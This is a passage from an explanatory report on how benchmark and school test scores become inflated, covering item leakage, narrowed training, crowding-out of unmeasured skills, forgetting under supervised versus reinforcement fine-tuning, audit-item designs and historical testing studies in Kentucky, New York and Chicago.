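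The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of each type. These averages are calculated from the individual scores because the paper's printed average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mathematics training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
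| Supervised, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions raised mathematics scores by 22 points but lowered scores on non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, by 25. Reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores by 26 points and non-reasoning scores by 8. Mathematics scores can therefore improve without a loss on the non-reasoning tasks.

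Most of the gains on other reasoning come from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the original model scored 10.7% and the trained models 65% to 69%. Without ACPBench, the original model averages 36.6% and the two supervised models average 37.5% and 35.7%, so their apparent transfer disappears. Both supervised models also became worse at programming, with LiveCodeBench scores falling from 29.7% to 21.9% and 23.5%. The model trained with reinforcement learning still averages 46.2% without ACPBench, so its gains extend beyond that benchmark.

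Some of the losses may also reflect the form of the answers. The supervised models scored about 2% and 3% on HaluEval, a test of recognising invented facts that normally asks for a yes or no. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so these models were probably failing to answer in the expected form. The team also asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The supervised model's output contained 158 words or word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently, including many like "Wait" and "Hmm", while the output of the model trained with reinforcement learning contained 14.

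A user who asks for an email and gets a page of deliberation is worse off whether the model has lost knowledge or only picked up a habit of answering badly. But a developer might fix the habit with a little further training, while lost knowledge would take more work to restore. The experiment also compares each model only with its own starting point. To measure crowding-out fully, the team would need to compare it with another copy given the same amount of training on a broad mixture of tasks.

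### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the cause of the difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, to compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task. They tested the language models' older skills on six benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. As the new skill improved, the older ones hardly changed with reinforcement learning but declined substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

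The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had changed the model's answers on the new task. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the new task's questions. For one question it is

KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the trained model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers.

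Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers the model already gives, so it might keep A and B in their original ratio and end with about 74% A, 25% B and 1% wrong, a divergence of about 0.43. If the supplied answers are always B, supervised fine-tuning might instead end with 1% A, 98% B and 1% wrong, a divergence of about 2.74. Both models are right 99% of the time, so they get the same score.

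Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, while the size of the change in the network's parameters explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

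The team could also test this directly in the small network, by working out which correct labels would change its answers least and using those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original answers, which supervised fine-tuning can also do if the examples are chosen carefully. Another experiment showed that the benefit came from training on the model's own answers, and that penalising wrong ones made little difference.

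These results suggest that developers can avoid much of the forgetting without giving up the higher score. They may not hold for the largest models, which the study did not test, and the team could not explain why a larger change on the new task damages older skills. Supervised fine-tuning may be the more harmful method, but Haupt and colleagues found that it was the cheapest way to improve half of their items. They did not measure what else it damaged. Even when a training method preserves old skills, it uses staff and computing time that could have improved them.

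### OpenAI and the writing of GPT-5.2

Developers rarely say in public that improving one ability held back another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close in January 2026, when someone at a meeting with developers asked about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was hard to read. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* and TechRadar both quote his reply, "I think we just screwed that up", and his hope that future versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said the company had prioritized coding and reasoning, and he described the decline as a trade-off in resources rather than a permanent direction.

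Altman's explanation fits crowding-out through a shift in resources, but it is weak evidence that benchmarks caused the shift. Customers pay for coding and reasoning, so OpenAI could have made the same choice without any leaderboards. Altman gave no measurements in these reports, and GPT-4.5 was a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new priorities. Later training may also have damaged the writing. As chief executive, Altman also has some reason to prefer the explanation that makes the problem easiest to fix.

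### Why broad progress doesn't settle the question

Many people would regard crowding-out as a minor concern because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most others. For example, Ho and colleagues' single capability number predicted scores well on most benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, Huan's model improved at non-reasoning tasks after training only on mathematics questions. If skills generally support each other, optimizing for one should improve the others.

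This is a good argument against the idea that unmeasured abilities usually get worse, but it doesn't show that they improved as much as they could have. Suppose three developers have budgets of 1, 4 and 9 units, and spending on one skill doesn't improve the other. If each splits its budget evenly, the smallest developer gains 7.1 on both skills, the next 14.1 and the largest 21.2. If a leaderboard leads all three to spend 80% on the measured skill, the smallest gains 8.9 on the measured skill and 4.5 on the unmeasured one, the next gains 17.9 and 8.9, and the largest gains 26.8 and 13.4.

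The correlation between the two skills is 1 in both cases, because a larger budget raises both. Yet with the leaderboard, every developer's unmeasured skill gains 37% less than it would have with an even split. A chart of progress would not show this loss, because the unmeasured skill still improves as budgets grow. A negative correlation would also be hard to interpret, because developers with similar budgets may specialise to suit different customers.

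Rankings can also be accurate when the effort behind them is wasted. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) gives the example of the GRE. Applicants spend time and money on test-taking techniques that probably build few lasting skills. If stronger applicants learn these techniques as easily as weaker ones, the scores still rank them usefully for graduate schools.

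To find out whether that has happened with AI models, researchers need to compare developers who have similar resources but face different pressure. Adding more models whose developers all pursue the same scores wouldn't help, no matter how many benchmarks the models are tested on.

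## Measuring the three parts in one study

A study that estimates every term in the formula for splitting a score gain needs several sets of items, two dates and two systems. It should be planned in advance, because starting scores and a comparison system are hard to recover later.

### The full design

In the earlier example, the coding assistant's bug-fixing score rose from 60 to 80 while the target rose by only 6.2 points. At the start and end of the year, the team tests the assistant on the benchmark's fixed items, on fresh items of the same kind, and on four sets of audit items that are increasingly unlike the benchmark. The first set changes the format by asking for an explanation of a bug instead of a correction. The second changes the topic to database queries, and the third changes the setting to a fault somewhere in a large codebase. The fourth tests program design and code review,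 which the benchmark doesn't cover. A comparison system that began the year with the same scores takes the same tests.

| Items | Share of target | Both at start | Assistant at end | Comparison system at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bug fixes | – | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| Fresh bug fixes | 40% | 60 | 74 | 66 |
| Explaining a bug (new format) | 10% | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| Database queries (new topic) | 10% | 50 | 54 | 55 |
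| Large codebase (new setting) | 10% | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| Design and review (never touched) | 30% | 50 | 48 | 55 |

These invented results match the totals in the earlier example. The average of the last four rows, weighted by their shares of the target, rises from 50 to 51 for the assistant and from 50 to 55 for the comparison system, so the split is again 6 points of item overfitting, 5.4 of narrowing and 2.4 of crowding-out. The separate rows also show that the push for a higher score put the assistant 3 points ahead of the comparison system in explaining bugs but 7 points behind in design and review. The team has to set the shares before it sees the results, or it could choose shares that make the inflation look small.

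If item overfitting were the only cause, the extra gain would appear only in the first row, and the two systems would match from the second row on. If narrowing were the only cause, the extra gain would hold on the fresh items and then shrink further down the table, until the two systems scored the same on the distant rows. Crowding-out puts the comparison system ahead on the distant rows, even if both systems improved.

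Several other problems can produce the same patterns. If the fresh items have leaked, the first two rows agree and overfitting looks like narrowing. Coaching on style can also look like narrowing, so the team needs some items that change the style but keep the content. If the large-codebase items are so hard that both systems score close to zero, those items can't show a real gain or loss.

The comparison system can also be misleading. If it too improved more on the fixed items than on the fresh ones, the questions probably leaked through ordinary web text, and the developer's push for a higher score was not the only cause of the gap. If the comparison system's developers were chasing the same leaderboard, they will have neglected design and review as well, and crowding-out will seem to be zero.

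### Making fresh items equally hard

Testing on both dates cancels a constant difference in difficulty between the fixed and fresh items. But people often start to suspect a benchmark only after it has been public for years, when they can measure only today's gap. The estimate of overfitting then depends entirely on how well the two sets match.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this situation. They write a new set of items for an old benchmark, called a retro-holdout, and try to show that it could have come from the same source as the original. They check whether older models find the two sets equally hard, whether the questions are similar in meaning, and whether a trained classifier or a person can tell the sets apart. They applied the method to questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat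 popular falsehoods. Of the 20 models they tested, some had scores inflated by as much as 16 percentage points.

The older models are the best check on whether the new items are as hard as the old ones, because a model whose training data ended before the benchmark appeared can't have learned its answers. If it scores 60% on the old items and 55% on the new ones, the new ones are probably harder, and the team can replace some of them or subtract the 5 points.

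The two sets may differ in difficulty even if an older model's scores on them do not differ significantly. If the model scores about 60% on 500 items from each set, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. A team could therefore miss that the new items were 6 points harder. That gap would be enough to produce the whole overfitting estimate in the example. Testing more old models helps only partly, because they all answer the same 1,000 items, and an unlucky choice of items affects them all.

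Old models may also be too weak to show whether two sets of questions are equally hard. On a hard multiple-choice test with four options, a model that is guessing can score about 25% on both sets even if one is much harder than the other. Human solvers can check the difficulty instead, although questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

### How many items it takes

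Suppose a system scores 80% on 500 fixed items and 74% on 500 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is more than twice as large, so it is unlikely to be chance. With 100 items in each set, the standard error is 5.9 points, and a gap of 6 could easily be luck.

The change in the gap is harder to estimate because the starting gap has its own error. If both starting scores are 60% and all four scores are independent, the standard error of the change rises to 4.1 points. The estimate of 6 points of overfitting then has a 95% interval from about −2 to 14.

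Pairing the results by using the same 500 fixed items and the same 500 fresh items on both dates reduces the error, because a year later the assistant will still solve most of the items its early version could solve. If an item's results on the two dates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.9 points and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 11.7. On the fixed items, that correlation means the later version solves about 111 items that the early version failed and fails about 11 that the early version solved. For an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, the team would need about 900 items in each set with this pairing and about 1,800 without it.

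These figures assume that the items are independent. If 500 questions come from 50 codebases, with 10 questions on each, a system that misunderstands one codebase may fail all 10. If results on questions about the same codebase have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 questions give as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the 2.7 points become 4.4.

Measuring crowding-out takes even more data. Suppose the assistant and the comparison system both answer the same 500 items from the unmeasured part and score 51% and 55%. If their results on each item have a correlation of 0.5, the 2.4 points of crowding-out have a standard error of about 1.3, so the interval still includes zero. Training is also partly random, so two systems built the same way can score differently. If scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each system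 has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, however many items the team uses. Averaging four runs of each reduces this to 1.4 points.

School testing has the same problem with noise. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools for each state, subject and grade. Even so, reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, estimate a reliability of 0.45 for its two-year trends, so less than half of the variation among the observed trends reflects real differences. For state tests, the estimates range from 0.49 to 0.61. If one state's NAEP trend is 0.10 standard deviations above average, the best estimate of its true trend, based on that trend alone, is only about 0.045 above average.

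Averages over many states are more dependable. The paper finds that state trends exceeded NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. Earlier studies of 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and of four states in the 1990s both put the excess at 0.08. Some of the excess may be inflation from test preparation, but Reardon and colleagues also mention differences in content and curriculum, strategic selection of pupils, and cheating.

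About half of the possible state trends were unusable, often because a state had changed its test or its pass marks. The researchers also looked for changes missing from their own records by reviewing the documents for cases where the two trends differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations. They mixed in placebo cases with differences under 0.05, and the reviewers didn't know which were which. The reviewers found a few real changes, none among the placebos. A benchmark auditor could check for unreported changes to a harness in the same way.

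### Putting the audit inside the test

A separate audit test has other drawbacks besides noise. Koretz and Béguin point out that NAEP is given in only three grades and not every year, and that its scores are on a different scale from those of state tests. Pupils who know a test doesn't count may also try less hard. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, which mix audit items into the high-stakes test so that the same pupils answer both kinds of item under the same conditions.

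Content audit items test material that matters to the target but is missing from the ordinary items, so they can detect narrowing. Style audit items keep the content but change an incidental feature, so they can detect coaching. If every graph of a straight line on a test has a positive slope and a positive intercept, a style audit item might use a line that slopes downwards. Comparing audit items with ordinary items is most powerful when each audit item is matched to an ordinary item that differs only in the feature being investigated.

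The main design choice is when to add the audit items. If designers include them from the first year, before anyone has prepared for the test, they can measure the items' starting difficulty. But they can't yet tell which patterns the test will repeat or which ones teachers will exploit. The audit items may also become familiar, though rotating several sets reduces that risk. Designers who wait two or three years can read the test-preparation books and write items that avoid what the books teach, but they can no longer measure how hard those items were before preparation began.

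The loss is serious because of linking, the procedure that keeps scores comparable from year to year. Test designers reuse some items and treat better performance on them as better ability. Suppose pupils learn nothing new, but coaching raises their success on the reused items from 60% to 70%. Linking counts this as real progress. The designers also add an audit item, which 50% of the pupils get right. Because linking has overestimated the pupils' ability, it also overestimates the item's difficulty. Their disappointing result on the audit item then seems to be due to its difficulty, and the inflation stays hidden.

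Koretz and Béguin offer two ways around this. The test can include some audit items from the start and add better-informed ones later, using the early ones as the link. Alternatively, pupils in another place, where the test carries no stakes, can take both kinds of items to establish their relative difficulty. This second method needs cooperation from schools with nothing to gain, and it assumes that the relative difficulty is the same in both places. Low motivation can also distort the results. In one high-school trial they knew of, most pupils didn't answer the difficult questions that required a written response.

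AI developers have a simpler solution than schools, whose eighth-graders will have changed by the following year. If someone has kept a copy of last year's system, developers can run it on this year's items.

When there is no usable starting point, researchers can test whether the gap between ordinary and audit items is larger where they expect more inflation. Koretz and Béguin describe an early study in Kentucky that compared reused items with new ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new items were modestly harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools with larger score gains. There was no such pattern in reading. The study may have underestimated the effect, because the new items were not designed as audits and resembled the reused ones, so preparation for one probably helped with the other.

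### Three trials in New York

In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried the method on New York's mathematics tests in three grades. They chose New York because earlier evidence had established severe inflation there, so they could check whether audit items detected it. In the first three years of the testing programme, the average eighth-grade score had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over a slightly longer period.

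The first study added six audit items to each form of a statewide trial of new questions. The second put audit items into the real test, but only four for each pupil. The third used new questions that the state itself had added to the test as its audit items. Partly because of worries about inflation, the state had lengthened the test and included standards it had never tested before.

The audit items had no baseline, so the raw difference between scores on them and on the ordinary items meant little. Instead, the researchers looked at which pupils had larger differences. They focused mainly on "bubble students", who had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before, because schools have a direct incentive to push those pupils over it. They also looked at pupils' backgrounds, because earlier research had found more drilling on test-style questions in schools with many poor pupils.

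In many of the trials, the difference was larger for groups where the researchers expected more inflation, including bubble students and pupils in poorer schools. The result for bubble students is more convincing, because school poverty is related to many other things that could make unfamiliar questions harder.

Several trials found no inflation. Because inflation was already well documented, these results are mostly evidence about the method, and the researchers describe their designs as severely biased towards finding no effect. The first study had small samples of pupils, who may not have tried hard on a trial that didn't count. The second had plenty of pupils, but its results depended heavily on which four questions each pupil saw. The third had more pupils and more audit items, but the researchers hadn't chosen the items, which were all of one type. The trials are reasonable evidence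 that audit items can detect severe inflation, but they don't show how to write a set that does so reliably, and they don't measure how many points of a gain are inflated.

*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010), a short comment that preceded the trials, criticised the proposal and discussed cheating and computerised adaptive testing, among other subjects. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier answers, and it needs a large, varied pool of items to keep its questions secure. Such a pool gives teachers less to predict, which could make separate audit items seem unnecessary, but pupils can still be coached if the item writers share the same habits, such as always giving right triangles whole-number sides. Koretz and Béguin had considered making the whole test unpredictable but judged it impractical, because it would require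 too many new tasks and complicate linking.

### Items that become too easy

Changes in the relative difficulty of items can also expose inflation. The standard tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each person and the difficulty of each item together. Koretz and Béguin use a version in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

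Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak, and c is the probability of a correct guess.

Suppose a reused item and an audit item both have four options, so c is 0.25, and a is 1. A typical pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of both items gets each right 62.5% of the time. A year later, the typical pupil gets the reused item right 79.8% of the time and the audit item 71.7% of the time. The audit result implies that ability rose by 0.5, but ability alone would have to rise by 1 to explain the result on the reused item. The reused item must therefore have become 0.5 units easier for some other reason, and coaching is a likely one.

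Researchers fit one model in which every item's difficulty stays fixed and another in which the difficulty of reused items can change. If the second model fits much better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, some items have drifted. Researchers can then check whether the items that drifted most are the ones they already suspected. They can also look for features that the drifted items share, but they need new data to confirm any pattern they find.

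The same method works for AI if many systems take the place of pupils. Suppose an item is among the 50 on a benchmark that older systems most often get wrong. If a new family of systems nearly always gets it right but fails a matched fresh item, the original has probably leaked.

However, difficulty drift is always relative to the other items. If every item becomes easier by the same amount, the change shows up as a rise in estimated ability. A leak of the entire benchmark would therefore go unnoticed without audit items as a fixed reference. Items can also become easier without being leaked. For example, a question about an obscure programming library gets easier once the library becomes popular and thousands of people write about it.

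### What latent-factor models add

The same idea applies to whole benchmarks. A latent-factor model assumes that a few underlying abilities, called factors, produce most of the pattern in a table of scores and that the rest is error. In the simplest version, a system's score on a benchmark is the benchmark's average, plus the system's ability multiplied by how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, plus an error. If the model predicts 70% for a system that scores 82%, the extra 12 points could come from leaked items, practice on that type of task or a real speciality. Researchers can tell which only by testing the system on fresh and audit items.

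*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the factors in such models often just reflect the size of the language model. Scaling laws, which predict scores from size and training data, ignore measurement error. The paper combines the two approaches by using size to help predict abilities, and abilities to predict scores with some error. On results from a large public leaderboard, the combined model predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws did. This gives anyone studying inflation a fairer expectation for each score, because a surprising score need not mean that a model is unusually large or small.

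But no such model can measure an ability that none of its benchmarks tests. Suppose none of 30 coding benchmarks checks whether code is easy to maintain. Two systems with identical scores on all 30 get the same factor values, even if one writes clear code and the other writes code that nobody can change safely. Adding another hundred systems would make the estimates more precise but add no information about maintainability. Factor values can also include inflation that all the systems share, as can the single capability number in Ho and colleagues' study.

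A target such as school mathematics consists of whatever people decide pupils should be able to do, whereas a factor is whatever makes the existing scores rise and fall together.

### When there is no comparison system

Crowding-out is the hardest of the three terms to identify because it depends on U0, the level the unmeasured abilities would have reached without the pressure. Hardly anyone builds a second system to estimate U0.

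*Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items* (Briggs, 2010), a reply in the same debate over self-monitoring assessments, called for experiments in place of audit items. Experiments are the right way to measure crowding-out. Researchers could attach high stakes to a test in some randomly chosen schools and not in others, then compare everything the pupils had learned. Few governments would agree to that, but an AI developer can train two copies of a model without needing permission. The obstacle is mostly cost, so researchers usually have to use substitutes.

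Comparing checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, takes the fewest resources. Testing one from before the benchmark-related training and one from after it shows whether other abilities declined. In the table, the design and review score fell from 50 to 48, so crowding-out was at least 2 points if the ability would not have declined anyway. The true figure was 7, because the comparison system improved by 5. A better method is to continue training from the same checkpoint twice, once on bug fixes and once on a broad mixture of tasks, with the same amount of computing power. The second copy gives an estimate of U0.

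An ablation run repeats the training with one component removed or replaced. For example, a team might retrain a model with ordinary code in place of the bug-fixing examples. This isolates the effect of the data, but developers usually do it with small models, and the results may not hold for large ones. An ablation also can't show what the engineers who spent six months writing bug-fixing tasks would have achieved if they had worked on code review instead.

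Sister models are versions that a developer builds from the same base for different purposes, such as a coding model and a general one. Outsiders can often test existing sister models, but the models differ in training data, budget and intended customers, so it is hard to attribute a difference between them to one benchmark. The general model may also have been tuned for a leaderboard of its own. Suppose the developers tuned it to win votes in a chatbot ranking, and it scored 53 instead of 55 on the unmeasured part of programming. Comparing it with the coding assistant, which scored 51, would then give 0.6 × (53 − 51) = 1.2 points of crowding-out, half the true amount.

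## Three score rises taken apart

Few real score rises come with the full set of measurements. Researchers have to work with whatever tests, dates and comparison groups exist, and the evidence may identify one cause of inflation without showing whether the others also contributed.

### Every state above average

In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that pupils in his state kept scoring above the national average on a standardised test, even though the state did poorly on other measures of education. He surveyed the other states and found that every state reported above-average results on elementary school tests. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a town in a radio comedy where all the children are above average.

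Such results are possible without any inflation. A publisher sets the "national average" by testing a sample of pupils once, and schools then compare their pupils with that sample for years. South Carolina's 1989 results used averages from 1981. If pupils everywhere had improved in those eight years, most of them could be above the old average.

Cannell mainly blamed dishonest educators and lax security, and *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* (Phelps, 2010) defends that explanation. School districts bought these tests from commercial publishers and ran them without outside supervision. They could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same questions every year and mark the tests themselves. In South Carolina, teachers could look at the booklets before test day. If they taught the answers, that would be item overfitting. Extra time and altered answer sheets are changes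 in test conditions, which have to be ruled out before dividing a gain among the three causes.

Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and Lorrie Shepard put more weight on teaching to the test. They argued that teachers concentrated on the content and question formats known to appear often on the test, which could raise scores a lot even if nobody saw the questions in advance. That would be dimensional narrowing, possibly with some crowding-out.

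### What the state results can show

Phelps reanalysed Cannell's data. His rough measure of inflation was the number of percentage points by which a state exceeded the national midpoint, adjusted for how far the state was above or below average on NAEP, the federal test. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in 12 states with lax security and 8.9 in 6 states with tight security. Cannell's explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but if these states vary as much as the 20 that Phelps used in a later regression, the 1.7-point difference is only about half its standard error. States that changed their questions regularly averaged 9.3 points, and those that didn't averaged 10.0.

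In the regression, which also controlled for NAEP results and the presence of a high-stakes test, tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, but this could easily be due to chance. Phelps acknowledges that the regression is a poor test of Cannell's explanation. Most states had several testing programmes, and the survey let them choose which one's security to describe.

The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score. Phelps suggests that administrators in weak states inflated their results to compensate. But he used the same NAEP scores to calculate inflation, so some of the relationship is built in. His coefficient of −0.55 means that a state 10 points higher on NAEP was only 4.5 points higher on its own test, other things being equal. Cheating in weak states would produce this pattern, but so would two tests that measure somewhat different skills.

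Phelps also found about 6.5 points less inflation in states with high-stakes tests, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. He concludes that high stakes don't cause inflation. But he counts a test as high-stakes only if a law or regulation attaches consequences to the result, and just one of the tests in Cannell's data, in Texas, met that definition. In the other states with high-stakes tests, the suspicious scores came from a different test. Shepard's definition included tests that newspapers used to rank districts. Phelps himself writes that administrators wanted good results to advertise, so there was optimisation pressure even on the tests that didn't meet his definition.

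### The district that went back to its old test

Leaked questions and narrow teaching both raise scores on the usual test, so Cannell's figures can't be used to distinguish between them. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) collected the comparisons that Cannell's data lacked, in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name.

The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until the spring of 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The results are in grade equivalents, which count school years and academic months (tenths of a school year). The national midpoint for the spring of third grade is 3.7.

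| Mathematics test | Year | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, last year of use | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, first year of use | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, fourth year of use | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C again, old norms | 1990 | 3.83 |
| Test C again, newer norms | 1990 | 3.7 |

The published score dropped by about half a year when the district changed tests, then rose by six months between 1987 and 1990. But in 1990 the median school scored 3.7 on Test C, which pupils had not prepared for and which used norms of about the same age as Test B's. This matched the 1987 result, which suggests that most of the rise was specific to Test B. The comparison is rough because the two tests have different scales. Updating the norms lowered the Test C results by only a month or two, so old norms were a minor part of the problem here.

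The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on Test C, by three months at most. About 750 pupils took both tests, and their median score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

Two further tests help to identify the cause. A few weeks after the district's own testing, 136 pupils took a parallel form of the Test B mathematics test, with different questions of the same kind. Their median was at the 78th percentile on both forms, with a grade equivalent of 4.9 on the original and 4.8 on the parallel form. If leaked answers had raised the original score, the score on the parallel form should have been clearly lower. Koretz and colleagues admit that practice from the first test could have hidden a drop. But if a leak had raised scores by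 six or seven months, practice would have had to raise them by as much in a few weeks to hide it.

Another group of pupils took a test that the researchers wrote to match the content of Test B and the district's curriculum, but with other formats, such as open-ended questions. Because those formats were harder, the researchers used results from two other districts to put the tests on the same scale. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the original district scored 7 months and 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on Test B.

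Item overfitting on Test B was therefore close to zero in mathematics, unless the parallel form had also leaked. The inflation came mostly from narrowing, including coaching on format. The study doesn't establish whether crowding-out occurred. Schools had been preparing for Test C in 1986, so that year's score was probably inflated too, and the four-month fall in the score by 1990 may not reflect a loss of skill. The study also had no similar district without test pressure for comparison, so it couldn't show what pupils would otherwise have learned.

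The reading results are less consistent. The median school's score fell by eight months when the district adopted Test B and had recovered by only one month by 1990. The median pupil then did about as well on Test C as on Test B, perhaps because scores on Test B had hardly risen, so there was little gain to inflate. Yet pupils scored three months lower on the researchers' own reading test.

### Leaked answers or narrow lessons

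Phelps objects that there is no reason to expect two independently written tests to give the same result. He compared the primary-school mathematics standards of four states and listed many topics that only one or two included. Teachers may also have changed what they taught between 1986 and 1990 for reasons unrelated to the test. These are fair criticisms of the comparison with Test C, but they are weaker against the researchers' own test, which followed the content of Test B and the local curriculum.

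Phelps also argues that pupils try harder on a test that counts. But the parallel form didn't count either, and pupils scored almost the same on it. This makes him doubt that Test B had any real stakes. If he is right, the study still found a large gap between tests, but ordinary pressure from publicity would explain it, rather than formal sanctions.

He also argues that coaching has very small effects. He cites a review of 21 studies of preparation courses for the SAT, an American college admissions test, which found average gains of about 9 points in the verbal section and 16 in mathematics. But those courses are short, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a test influences what a class does all year.

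Phelps's criticisms of the study's scope are stronger. It covered one grade in one district, the researchers described their findings as preliminary, and nobody can repeat the work without knowing which tests they used. Koretz later called it a cluster-randomised experiment. The researchers randomly assigned tests to schools, but not the pressure, so the design is better at showing that scores failed to generalise than at showing why.

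Both explanations could be correct in different places, and they need different remedies. Leaks call for sealed booklets, outside supervisors and new questions each year. In the district that Koretz and his colleagues studied, students got the same mathematics score on new questions of the same kind, so tighter security would have left the inflation in place. That district needed a test with broader content and less predictable formats. In a state where teachers could open the booklets early, a broader test would have leaked just as easily.

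### Chicago after 1996

The stakes in Chicago were high even by Phelps's definition. Under a policy introduced in 1996–97, pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) used the records of individual pupils to study the policy's effects.

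By 2000, scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.20 higher in reading than pupils' backgrounds and earlier results predicted. Jacob also compared Chicago with other midwestern cities that had no such policy. Their scores had followed the same trend as Chicago's from 1993 to 1996, then stayed roughly level while Chicago's rose. By this comparison, the policy raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

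The largest gains were in low-achieving schools, which were most at risk of probation. In sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in the weakest group of schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more than similar pupils in the strongest group. All this is good evidence that the pressure caused the rise, which the 1991 study could not establish. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where their scores often didn't count, but Jacob's estimates allow for changes in the mix of pupils.

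The rise in Iowa scores does not by itself show that the pupils knew more mathematics. They also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program (IGAP), which had no consequences under the city's policy. Like the Iowa test, it was timed and multiple-choice, but it reportedly put more emphasis on problem-solving. Chicago had been catching up with other Illinois cities on the IGAP since 1993. After 1996 it did not catch up any faster, and Jacob's estimates suggest a slight slowdown.

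This is evidence of narrowing, but its strength depends on how IGAP scores would have changed without the policy. The scores kept rising, which Jacob treats as the continuation of an earlier trend rather than an effect of the policy. But he also notes that schools may have seen the IGAP as the test that mattered before 1995, so the earlier trend may have included inflation. If teachers stopped preparing students for the IGAP and scores still rose, some of the later increase could be real learning. The IGAP data also end in 1998, before the largest gains on the Iowa test.

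### Fractions, word problems and the last page

Chicago used the same form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, which let Jacob compare results on identical questions. Between the two earlier years and 1998, the success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points on mathematics questions about basic skills and by 1.7 points on those that required more complex skills, such as estimation and problem-solving. Computation with fractions improved by 5.7 points, while word problems with several steps improved little, if at all. The skills that improved most were easier to teach and appeared more often on the Iowa test than on the IGAP.

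This uneven progress explains only part of the gap between the two tests. If two-thirds of the Iowa questions tested basic skills but both groups of skills mattered equally to the target, the average gain would be 3.2 points on the test and 2.8 on the target, a difference of 0.4. If the policy hardly affected IGAP scores, something else must have limited the gain, such as coaching on the style of the Iowa questions or greater effort on the test that counted.

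The reading results provide direct evidence of effort. Gains were similar for all types of question but larger at the end of the test than at the start. After allowing for difficulty, success rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob suggests that pupils kept concentrating for longer because the result mattered. They also left fewer questions blank, but even if all the extra answers were guesses, they would explain only 10% to 15% of the gains on the Iowa test.

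Extra effort doesn't fit neatly into any of the three causes. It would raise scores on fresh items too, so it would count as progress on the measured slice under the formula, although the pupils might read no better. Their earlier scores may have understated how well they could read.

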